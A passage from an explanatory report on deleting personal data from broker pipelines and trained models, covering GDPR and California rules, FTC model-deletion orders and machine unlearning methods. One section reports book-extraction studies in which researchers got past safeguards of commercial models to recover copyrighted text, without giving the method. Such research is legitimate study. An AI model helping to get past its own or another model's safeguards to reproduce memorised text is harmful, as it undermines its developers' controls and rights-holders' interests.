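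At a penalty of $200 per person per day, a broker that failed to process 1,000 requests for 30 days would owe up to $6 million. Industry representatives have asked CalPrivacy to limit enforcement during the first year, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California's Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow*. They can argue that hashed identifiers are hard to match accurately. But brokers have known about the duty since 2023, and a year without fines would give the least careful ones much less reason to download the list. Registered brokers also complain about the annual fee, which rises from $6,000 to $9,500 in 2027. White reports a suggestion that the agency cover the increase with fines on unregistered brokers instead.

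### After the customer presses delete

Suppose the European budgeting customer presses delete on 1 February 2027. The operator normally has until 1 March to report what it has done. The request has to reach several kinds of copies.

| Copy | Who passes on the request | What the holder must do |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's tables | The customer | Erase the data, unless an exception applies |
| Spreadsheets that the operator's staff made | Nobody, unless staff remember them | The same, if the operator can find them |
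| The enrichment vendor and its sub-processors | The operator, then each company in turn | Delete as instructed |
| The scoring firm | The operator, under Article 19 | Decide whether a ground for erasure applies to the payments and the score |
| The lender | The scoring firm, if it erases its copy | Decide for itself |
| The training-set supplier, with coded records it can't link to anyone | Perhaps the operator | Possibly nothing under the GDPR |
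| The model developer | Perhaps the supplier | Depends on what the law requires of a trained model |

A request that passes from company to company can take months. Suppose each company's contract allows it 30 days to act, and each uses all of that time before passing the instruction on. If the operator instructs the enrichment vendor on 1 March, the vendor tells the labelling firm on 31 March, the labelling firm tells the AI service on 30 April, and the AI service deletes its copy on 30 May. The GDPR's requirement to act without undue delay should prevent some of this delay, but every company adds a chance that the message gets lost. Under California's design, all registered brokers read the same list, so one broker's failure doesn't stop the others from receiving the request.

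Companies could build something similar by contract. The training-set supplier can't tell which of its rows belong to the customer, but the operator kept the key and knows the customer's code. The operator could publish a list of deleted codes and require the supplier, and everyone who buys from the supplier, to check the list each month and remove the matching rows. The operator wouldn't need to share any names. The supplier would have to agree to this before the sale, because the operator has little leverage afterwards. A buyer that replaced the codes with its own could no longer use the list.

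Some copies have to survive the request. Under Article 17, a company may keep data it needs for legal claims. If the customer sues the lender over a refused loan, the lender's record of the score and the wrong income may be the customer's best evidence. Article 18 lets the customer ask a company to keep such data but stop using it for anything else.

A court can also order a company to preserve records that its users have asked it to delete, because the other side in a lawsuit may need them. Those users may have no part in the case or say in the order. If the order comes from a court outside the EU, a company under the GDPR can't rely on the exception for legal obligations, which covers only duties under EU or member state law. It would have to rely on the exception for legal claims or find another ground for keeping the data.

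The operator must also pass such an order down the pipeline by telling the enrichment vendor to suspend deletion, and the vendor must tell the labelling firm. When the case ends, the operator must send a second message to restart deletion. If it forgets, or if the vendor has changed owners in the meantime, the customer's payment records remain in place years after the customer asked for their removal.

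## Does a trained model inherit the duties on its training data?

A developer that trained a model on the budgeting customer's payments can delete them from its training files like any other rows. It is harder to say whether the developer must also change or destroy the model. In Europe, that depends partly on whether anyone could still extract the customer's data from the weights. In the United States, the FTC has made companies destroy models because the companies obtained or used the training data unlawfully, regardless of what the weights retained.

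### What the weights retain

Memorisation means that a model has kept a training example in a form that someone can recover. Extraction means recovering it, usually by giving the model the start of a text and checking whether it continues with the original words. Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that nobody can find memorised text just by looking at the weights, because a language model has no separate copy of each document. Its weights determine how likely it is to produce each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and even the people who build a model usually can't say which weights hold which information. The model keeps only general patterns from most of its training data, but for some passages one continuation becomes so much more likely than any other that the model reproduces the text.

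Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured this for 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

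p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Even if every correct token had a 90% chance, the model would reproduce a 50-token passage only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). The researchers counted a passage as extracted if the model would reproduce it at least 0.1% of the time, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. Text that a model has not memorised almost never reaches that level.

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost entirely. It produced a near-perfect copy of the Harry Potter book when given only the first few words.

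Companies that sell access to a model can also filter its outputs and train it to refuse such requests. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, using the same Harry Potter book.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to get past safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
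| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The figures come from single runs with different settings, so they aren't a ranking of the models, and all four companies have since released newer models. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% of the text or less.

Researchers dispute how much memorised text fine-tuning can bring out of a model. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning three leading models to expand plot summaries into full text made them reproduce long passages from books that were not in the fine-tuning data. It puts the amount reproduced at up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, agrees that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text and accepts the longest matches, which run to hundreds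 of words, as genuine. But Cooper rejects the 85–90% figure because it counts matches of only five consecutive words, whereas researchers normally require 50 tokens, or about 37 words, to rule out coincidence. The experiment also generated about 100 times as much text as each book contains, from summaries that may have given away some of the wording.

This objection carries some weight because Cooper co-wrote the two extraction studies above, which found extensive memorisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) proposes a control for the same problem, which is to also test the model on similar texts that were not in its training data. If the model reproduces those just as often, a match is not evidence of memorisation.

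Famous books are an extreme case of memorisation, because they are widely copied and quoted online and models memorise repeated text more readily. A model is much less likely to memorise a rent payment that appears once in its training set. Whether a model retains a record also depends on the type of model. A scoring formula with 20 weights, fitted to 100,000 customers, has too few weights to record one customer's payment on 1 March 2026. But a nearest-neighbour model, which scores an applicant by finding the most similar past customers, normally keeps those customers' rows, so its developer can find and delete a row as in any database.

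### Does a model contain personal data?

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that a language model contains no personal data, because it stores fragments of words and mathematical relations between them. On this view, people have rights over what goes into an AI system and what comes out, but can't demand deletion from the model. A company could also lawfully use a model that someone else had trained unlawfully, as long as its own use complied with the GDPR.

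Europe's regulators took a different position that December in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The EDPB says that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even in a form that people can't read. Regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. To establish anonymity, the developer must show that the chance of extracting training data about individuals, or of obtaining it through queries, even by accident, is insignificant, considering all means reasonably likely to be used. A model designed to provide such data, for example one that imitates a particular person's voice, can never meet that test.

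Whether a model counts as anonymous can change over time. A developer might have good evidence that its model is anonymous, then let customers fine-tune it and find that the fine-tuned model outputs names and addresses from the original training data. The developer would probably have to test for that before relying on anonymity.

California's legislature reached a similar conclusion in AB 1008, which took effect in January 2025. The law amended the CCPA to state that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems capable of outputting it. A Californian's right to delete can therefore extend to a model, although the law does not specify how a company should delete personal information from one.

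### Does a model contain a copy of a work?

Two courts gave opposite answers to the copyright question in November 2025. A Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, against OpenAI. It held that the model contained copies of song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in its answers, and that both the model and the answers infringed copyright. The High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. Ahmed and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the Munich ruling was under appeal.

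The rulings differ partly because of their facts. In Munich, simple prompts were enough to produce the lyrics, while the High Court found that Stable Diffusion did not store Getty's images. American courts have not decided the question, though some have rejected the argument that a model is automatically a derivative of everything in its training data. The US Copyright Office thinks that weights can be copies. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find a copy only when the work is easy to extract from the model, a result they consider unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases, but had no clients when the article appeared.

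If a model's weights contain a copy of a book, a company that downloads them makes another copy, and may infringe copyright even if it never generates a line of the book. Fair use might still protect it. Cooper and colleagues point out that American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, such as bootleg DVDs, and could do the same to models. If the weights contain no copy, the book's author has to rely on claims about the training or about particular outputs.

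### When the training broke the law

Suppose the budgeting app sold its customers' payment data unlawfully, and a developer trained a model on it without a valid legal basis. The EDPB's opinion distinguishes three situations.

| Situation | Effect on later use of the model |
|---|---|
| The model retains personal data, and the developer deploys it | Case by case. If a regulator orders the developer to delete the data, the developer can't go on using it in the model. If the developer relies on legitimate interest, the unlawful training counts against it |
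| The model retains personal data, and another controller deploys it | Each company must show that its own processing is lawful. The regulator considers whether the deployer made "an appropriate assessment" of how the developer built the model |
| The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the unlawful training does not affect it. The GDPR still covers any personal data that users enter |

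The assessment in the second situation should cover the source of the data, including whether it came from a data breach, and whether a regulator or court has found that the processing broke the law. Regulators will expect more detail when deployment creates greater risks for the people in the training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare that their systems comply with data protection law. Regulators can take that declaration into account, but it isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

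A lender that deploys the developer's model would therefore have to ask where the transactions came from. If a regulator had already fined the app for selling them, the lender couldn't plausibly claim ignorance. But such findings tend to come late. Datatilsynet took nearly seven years to decide the Xandr case, and a lender checking only for rulings during that time would have found nothing. Asking about the source is more useful, but the EDPB doesn't say how far a deployer must go when a developer gives a vague answer.

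A regulator can also respond to the original training by fining the developer, temporarily restricting the processing, or ordering the erasure of the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. Where partial erasure is not possible, the regulator may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, if that is proportionate. The EDPB tells regulators to weigh the risks to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of personal data, and the technical and financial feasibility of the measure. They may also consider whether the developer could fix the problem another way, such as by retraining. If the app's records were a small part of the training set, a regulator would probably prefer retraining without them to erasing the model. The developer might then have to tell the lender about the erasure under Article 19.

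The third situation gives developers an incentive to train on unlawfully obtained data, make the model anonymous, and sell it to customers who need not worry about its origin. The EDPB says that a bare claim of anonymity is not enough and that regulators can still penalise the training. But it is unclear whether they could order the destruction of an anonymous model, because the EDPB says both that regulators can take the same corrective measures against the training, which include erasing a model, and that the unlawful training should not affect the model's later operation.

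The EDPB left purpose limitation out of its analysis. It noted that the compatibility test in Article 6(4) may be relevant but left regulators to apply it. Compatibility is probably the most important question for the budgeting customer, whose data went from budgeting to credit scoring to training. Later uses of the opinion have not answered it. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne drew on the opinion when it refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts, but the case was about the legal basis for training. In July 2025 the CNIL published guidance on how to determine whether a model falls under the GDPR.

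### Model deletion orders in the United States

In a series of settlements, the FTC has required companies to destroy models because the companies had collected or used the training data illegally. It does not need to show that a model retains any of that data. A 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica covered algorithms, but the settlement with Everalbum, announced in January 2021, set the pattern for later cases.

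Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that it had misled users about face recognition and kept photos that it had promised to delete when people deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had also combined faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to businesses. It had to delete the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts. It also had to delete any models or algorithms that it had developed even partly with Ever users' photos or videos, including models that were also trained on public images.

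| Year | Company | Data at issue | What the company had to delete besides data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | WW International, formerly Weight Watchers | Children's data from a diet app, without proper parental consent | Models and algorithms built with it |
| 2023 | Edmodo, an education platform | Pupils' data, without valid authorisation | Models and algorithms built with it |
| 2023 | Ring, a maker of home cameras | Customers' videos that Ring had reviewed unlawfully | Models, algorithms and other products derived from them |
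| 2023 | Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | Images from face recognition in its shops | Algorithms and other products built with them |
| 2024 | Avast, a security software company | Browsing data passed to its subsidiary Jumpshot | Products and algorithms that Jumpshot derived from it |

This remedy is stronger than the European one because a company can't escape it by proving that the model is anonymous. But these companies all settled, so the orders don't show whether a court would impose the same terms on a company that fought the case. An order also binds mainly the company that signs it. Everalbum's business customers had received its technology but no photos, and the order did not require them to stop using what they had bought. Rite Aid did have to tell third parties to delete the images and the algorithms built with them, but the third parties might not comply.

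In these cases, the company that had broken the rules also had the model, or controlled the subsidiary that had it. In the OkCupid case, the company that had broken the rules and the company that had the model were separate.

### OkCupid and Clarifai

In September 2014 the chief executive of Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, emailed a founder of the dating site OkCupid to ask for large sets of users' photos. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. OkCupid provided nearly three million photos, along with demographic and location data. Its privacy policy allowed it to share data with service providers, business partners and sister companies, but Clarifai was none of these. OkCupid did not notify users or give them a chance to opt out.

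Clarifai paid nothing for the data. The two companies signed no formal agreement, and OkCupid set no restrictions on what Clarifai could do with the photos. No contract therefore required Clarifai to keep the promises made to users.

The *New York Times* reported on Clarifai's use of the photos in 2019. The FTC alleges that OkCupid and its owner, Match, had tried to conceal the transfer since 2014, and that OkCupid denied to users that it had released their information to Clarifai. The agency had to go to court to make OkCupid hand over information for the investigation. It filed its case and a settlement on 30 March 2026.

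Clarifai deleted the photos and models a few weeks later, but the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) does not name Clarifai or require anyone to delete data or models. The defendants are Match Group Americas and Humor Rainbow, the company that operates OkCupid, and they neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order forbids them to misrepresent how they collect, use, share or delete personal information, and requires them to keep records and report on compliance. The FTC called the ban permanent when it announced the settlement, but the order expires 20 years after the court enters it.

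The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, probably because the agency's claim was deception and Clarifai had promised OkCupid's users nothing. The FTC could still have required OkCupid to ask Clarifai to delete the data, as it required General Motors to ask its data brokers. The agency lacked the power to fine the companies for these violations.

Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data. On 16 April it told the office of Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan that it had also destroyed the models it built with the photos and had never shared the data with anyone else. Trahan called this a step in the right direction but said the FTC should never have settled for less. An FTC spokesperson dismissed the criticism as baseless.

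Clarifai did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. Its assurance about third parties covers the data, but a company can license a model to customers without giving them any photos. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* notes that nobody knows whether the models survive elsewhere through licensing or in derived models. Clarifai had more than eleven years to build on the photos before deleting them, and its customers have included the US military.

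### What Anthropic has to destroy

The settlement of *Bartz v. Anthropic* requires Anthropic to destroy files but not its models. A federal judge approved the $1.5 billion agreement on 20 July 2026. It covers about 482,000 books that Anthropic downloaded from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, and pays roughly $3,000 per book before fees. It does not cover Books3.

According to the Bartz v. Anthropic plaintiffs' *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), Anthropic must destroy the original files and any copies made from them, and certify in writing that it has done so. The deadline is 30 days after final judgment or after any legal duty to preserve the files ends. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals, mostly about lawyers' fees, and lawsuits by around 100 authors and publishers who opted out. Those lawsuits might require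 Anthropic to keep the files as evidence for much longer.

Anthropic also stated in the agreement that no part of either library was in the training data of its commercially released language models. The Associated Press (2026) nevertheless reported that the company had used pirated copies to train its Claude chatbot. If Anthropic's statement is correct, there was no commercially released model trained on the libraries to destroy under the settlement. The statement doesn't cover models that Anthropic trained for research and never released.

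An earlier ruling in the case also explains the focus on files. The court had found that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that downloading pirated books and keeping them in a general library was not. Destroying the library therefore addresses the conduct that the court ruled was not fair use. The National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) explains that authors kept their claims over anything the models produce, and over conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. If Claude reproduced a long passage from one of the books, the book's author could still sue.

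### What developers must tell the next company

To make the assessment that the EDPB expects, a lender needs some information about the model's training data. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure, mainly from providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under Article 53, these providers must give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must cover the type and provenance of the training data and how the provider selected and prepared it, though the provider can protect its trade secrets.

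Providers must also publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the European Commission. They list the main public datasets and the largest scraped websites, but can describe private datasets in general terms if those datasets aren't publicly known. A developer that bought the customer's payments could probably write "financial transaction data from commercial suppliers" without naming the budgeting app. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence must still publish the summary, but they don't have to prepare the documentation for other companies unless the model poses systemic risk.

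A model built only for credit scoring is not a general-purpose model, but the Act classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Article 10 requires the provider of such a system to have data governance practices that cover the origin of the data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. This comes closer than any other rule in the Act to passing purpose limitation on to a developer. The provider has to record that the app collected the payments for budgeting, which would make it hard to claim later that it didn't know. The provider doesn't have to pass that record to the lender, only to include relevant information about the training data, where appropriate, in the instructions for use. The rules for high-risk systems also apply later than those for general-purpose models.

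### Distillation and synthetic data

A developer can also train a new model without using the original data. In distillation, the developer trains a model, often a smaller one, to imitate another model's outputs. The developer can instead train on synthetic data, which consists of artificial records that a model generates, such as payments by customers who don't exist. Both methods add a step between the customer's record and the final model, and the duties can weaken at that step.

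Suppose a generator trained on 100,000 customers' transactions produces transactions for 100,000 fictional customers. The developer needs a legal basis and a compatible purpose under the GDPR to train the generator, because the training data contains real payments. Whether the duties continue after that depends on the output. If a fictional customer pays the same rent on the same days and uses the same pharmacy as a real one, someone who knows the real customer might recognise them, and the record could still be personal data. If the generator has learned only general patterns, such as the share of income people usually spend on rent, the GDPR probably doesn't apply to the synthetic file or to a model trained on it.

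The EDPB's opinion doesn't set a special rule for distilled models, but its anonymity test can apply to each model separately. The original might retain personal data while the smaller model doesn't, or the developer might pass memorised text to the smaller model by training it on outputs that contain that text. Proving that the original is anonymous would help more than proving only that the smaller model is, because using a model that retains personal data to generate training examples may itself be unlawful processing.

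American deletion orders could extend further, depending on their wording. An order that covers any model developed "in whole or in part" with certain photos clearly includes one trained on the photos directly. A company could argue that a model distilled from that one used only its outputs, and the FTC could answer that those outputs exist because of the photos. An order could settle this by explicitly covering models derived from other models. Private contracts raise the same drafting problem. If the app's operator forbids its enrichment vendor to train on customer data, the vendor might claim that synthetic records are not customer data, so the ban should mention them.

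Providers use the European Commission's template to report whether they trained on synthetic data and which general-purpose models on the market generated it. A lender could look up the summaries for those models, but the customer's payments might be described there too only as commercially supplied financial data.

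## What can machine unlearning remove?

The surest way to remove the budgeting customer's payments from a model is to delete them from the training set and train a new model on the rest. This takes about as much computation as the original training, so repeating it for every request is often impractical for a large model. Machine unlearning instead changes the existing model so that it behaves as if the developer had never used the payments. This can be done exactly and with little computation for a simple credit-scoring model. For a large language model, the developer must either have prepared for deletions before training or use approximate methods whose effect may not last.

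### Exact and approximate unlearning

Training software usually starts from random weights and reads the records in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. A developer therefore can't test unlearning by comparing the result with a single retrained model. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) instead defines unlearning as exact if it is as likely to produce any given model as retraining without the customer's data would be.

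Approximate unlearning tolerates a small difference. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the usual definition. For every set R of possible models, it requires that

Pr[retrained model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model is in R] + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. The number ε limits how far the two probabilities can differ as a ratio, and δ is a small allowance on top. If both are zero, the unlearning is exact.

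Let R be the set of models that would refuse a loan to a particular applicant, and suppose that retraining would produce a model in R 20% of the time. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, unlearning must produce one between about 18% and 22% of the time. The rule works in both directions, so a method also fails if it damages the model so badly that retraining would hardly ever produce it.

The definition comes from differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one record can affect the model. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a model trained this way already meets the definition for a single deletion without any change. Bourtoule and colleagues don't regard this as deletion, because the record still has some influence, and a model that no record influenced would have learned nothing. The guarantee also weakens as more records are deleted. When δ is zero, removing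 k records multiplies ε by k, so fifty deletions raise an ε of 0.1 to 5, which would let the two probabilities differ by a factor of up to about 148. A customer with 600 payments counts as 600 records unless the developer treated the whole payment history as one record.

### Simple scoring models

Suppose the credit-scoring firm predicts missed loan payments from rent share alone, using one weight. Let x be a customer's rent share, and let y be 1 if the customer has missed a payment and 0 otherwise. The best-fitting weight is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x². With 100,000 customers, these sums might be 4,000 and 10,000, which gives a weight of 0.4.

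The firm recorded a rent share of 0.5 and no missed payments for the budgeting customer. To remove the customer, it subtracts 0 from the first sum and 0.25 from the second. The new weight is 4,000 ÷ 9,999.75, or about 0.40001, exactly what the firm would get by retraining on the other 99,999 customers. With more features, the sums become tables of sums, but the subtraction works the same way. The firm has to subtract these values before erasing the customer's row, because afterwards it no longer knows what to subtract.

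Many credit scores use logistic regression, which has no such formula. Bourtoule and colleagues describe a method that adjusts the weights in a single step and adds random noise to hide the small trace that remains. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) offers a guarantee for this kind of removal in the family of models that includes logistic regression. The guarantee covers removing any group of people up to a fixed size, but there is a small probability that the training data will be of a kind for which it fails.

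A decision tree sorts customers by a series of questions, such as whether rent takes more than 40% of income. Removing one customer's data seldom changes which question sorts the others best. *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (2020) uses this fact in DaRE, a type of model made of many decision trees. DaRE stores statistics at each question, so the software can check whether a deletion changes the choice of question and rebuild only the affected branches.

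### SISA training

Large neural networks have no sums to subtract from, because each step of training depends on all the earlier ones. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed to limit how far a record's influence can spread. They called the method SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. The developer divides the training data at random into shards, say 20, with each record in only one of them.
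2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the models exchange nothing during training.
3. It feeds in each shard's data in slices and saves the weights before adding a new slice.
4. To make a prediction, it runs all 20 models and takes a majority vote or averages their answers.

If the customer asks for deletion, the developer finds the shard with the customer's data, goes back to the weights it saved before adding the customer's slice, and retrains that one model from there without the data. The result is exact because the other 19 models were never trained on the data.

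The retraining avoided by sharding shrinks quickly as deletion requests accumulate. If K people request deletion at once and each person's record is in one of S shards chosen at random, a given shard contains none of those records with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The expected share of shards to retrain is therefore 1 − (1 − 1/S)^K.

| Requests in the batch | 20 shards | 100 shards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
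| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

If a training set covers 100,000 customers in 20 shards and fifty of them ask for their data to be removed, handling the requests together means retraining on about 92,000 records, almost the whole set. Handling each request as it arrives means retraining on about 5,000 records each time, or 250,000 for all fifty. But the developer can't wait long to group requests, since the GDPR normally gives it a month to act on each one.

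More shards would help, but each model then learns from less data. In experiments by Bourtoule and colleagues, accuracy on simple tasks fell by more than five percentage points with more than 20 shards. With 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA handled eight deletions from a dataset of shoppers' purchases 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and lost less than two points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder photograph-recognition task, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions and lost about 19 points. In another test, starting from a model already trained on public images removed most of this kind of loss. Slicing alone makes a single deletion at most 1.5 times as fast on average, and the developer must store every saved copy.

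A developer with payment data needs to keep each customer's payments in one shard. If a customer's 200 payments were spread at random over 20 shards, nearly every shard would contain some of them, and one deletion request would mean retraining nearly everything. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) also points out that the guarantee holds only if people's requests don't depend on the models that the developer has published. Someone who asks for deletion after seeing a model reproduce their data breaks that condition. The paper's remedy is to draw each shard independently of the others.

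A developer has to choose SISA before training. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that it can't be retrofitted to an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B.

The method in *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) keeps a single model but also needs preparation. The software logs which records it uses at each step, along with the random seeds and other settings, and saves checkpoints. To delete a record, the developer returns to the last checkpoint before the record's first use and repeats the training with the record blanked out. In a test on a model with 2.8 billion weights, the method removed a random 5% of the records used in a round of further training. Every weight matched that of a separate reference run.

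This is as exact as deletion can be, but it can require a lot of computation. If training passes through the data once, a single record is used halfway through on average. With fifty scattered records, the earliest use comes after about 2% of the run on average, so the developer has to repeat nearly all of it.

### Approximate methods for language models

Most developers of language models have neither shards nor logs, so they adjust the finished model. They use a forget set, which contains the text to remove, and usually a retain set of other text on which the model should still perform well.

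The simplest method is gradient ascent. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts a text. Ordinary training lowers the loss, and gradient ascent raises it on the forget set. If the forget set contains the payment reference "rent Anna and Tom, flat 4", the model becomes less likely to continue "rent Anna and" with "Tom". Left unchecked, gradient ascent also ruins the model's performance on everything else, so developers often combine it with ordinary training on the retain set, a method called gradient difference.

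Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adapts a technique for teaching models to prefer some answers to others, treating the forget set as rejected answers. It compares the model being trained with the original and weakens its updates once the rejected text has become much less likely than it was. SimNPO removes the comparison with the original model. Both gradient ascent and NPO can move probability to a paraphrase with the same content, so the model might no longer produce the payment reference but still state that Anna and Tom share flat 4.

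Representation misdirection (RMU) alters the numbers that a model computes between input and output. Training pushes these numbers in a random direction for inputs from the forget set and keeps them close to their original values for inputs from the retain set.

These methods take much less computation than retraining, but the same method can have different effects on models that learned from the same data. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied the same unlearning method to each copy. For one model with eight billion weights, the forgetting score after gradient ascent ranged from 2.9 to 14.9, depending only on the order. The model forgot most slowly when the data to be unlearned had come last in training.

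The researchers also proved that, for a simple linear model, training on the same data in two different orders can produce models whose predictions diverge exponentially as gradient ascent continues. At most one of the two can then stay close to the retrained model. A company that downloads a model without its training history therefore can't guarantee that unlearning with only the forget set will approximate retraining. The proof doesn't cover methods that also use the retained data or that prepare for deletion during training, so it favors SISA and similar designs over shortcuts that use only the forget set.

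### Benchmark results

Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks published in 2024. TOFU fine-tunes a model on questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, then tests how well unlearning methods make it forget some of them. MUSE does the same with news articles and books. Using invented authors means researchers can be sure that the model had not seen them before fine-tuning, and they can train a comparison model without the authors to be forgotten.

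*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU, giving each 27 rounds of tuning. It scored every model on forgetting, privacy and usefulness, and combined the scores with the harmonic mean, which is low if any one score is low. The privacy score is high when tests for whether the model was trained on the forgotten authors give the same results as they do for a model that never was.

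| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

Gradient difference has the highest forgetting score but the worst overall result. The retrained model scores only 0.31 on forgetting, because it can answer some questions partly right without having trained on data about the authors. A model that scores far higher behaves differently from any model that never had the data, and this difference can reveal that something was removed. SimNPO comes closest to the retrained model, but its privacy score of 0.63 is well short of 1.00. The ranking also depends on how the researchers combine the scores,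 and another method they tried gave a very different order.

These scores can be unreliable. Dorna and colleagues tested twelve of them on 60 models, half of which had learned the information. A common score based on word overlap separated the two groups with a reliability of 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Extraction strength, which measures how easily someone can prompt the exact text out of a model, reached 0.92.

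A low score may also mean only that the model still stores the information but no longer shows it. Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, examined twelve unlearning methods for image classifiers. They located the internal features that identify a forgotten category and strengthened them while the model ran. With most methods, the model recognised much of the forgotten category again. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, similarly argue that language-model benchmarks reward developers for keeping information out of the answers without testing whether the result resembles a retrained model.

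### When forgotten content comes back

A lender that downloads the developer's model may compress it to run on cheaper computers. Quantisation, the usual method, rounds each weight to one of 16 levels for four-bit storage or 256 for eight-bit. Unlearning methods that preserve a model's usefulness change most weights only slightly, and rounding can cancel these changes. If the levels are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.28, both values round to 0.3, so the compressed model has the weight it would have had without unlearning.

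*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) measures the effect on the news part of MUSE. After unlearning, the models kept on average about 13% of what the original had learned from the articles, and about 54% after four-bit compression. The lender could cause this without intending to and without having any of the forgotten text. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) finds that eight-bit compression, which has finer levels, harms unlearning much less. In the same tests, unlearning by gradient ascent alone survives even four-bit compression, but only because it changes the model enough to make it far less useful.

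Several researchers have responded by making fewer but larger changes to the model. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) edits selected layers, so that more of the altered weights still differ from the originals after rounding. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that, with its own method, MASC, four-bit compression raised the score for word-for-word memorisation of the MUSE news articles from 1.1 to 5.8 and the score for knowledge of them from 19.4 to 28.8. On the MUSE books, both scores fell slightly. MASC therefore limits the problem on news but doesn't remove it. Compression doesn't always bring content back. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026), which tests 150 unlearned models, notes that some common measures of retained text went down for many of them after compression.

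Fine-tuning can undo unlearning too. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model on only the English text. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two were almost indistinguishable. No real unlearning method could be expected to match outputs this closely, since the ideal model to copy is not normally available. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean text for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model recovered its Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. Its weights had evidently kept something from the Korean training that its outputs did not show.

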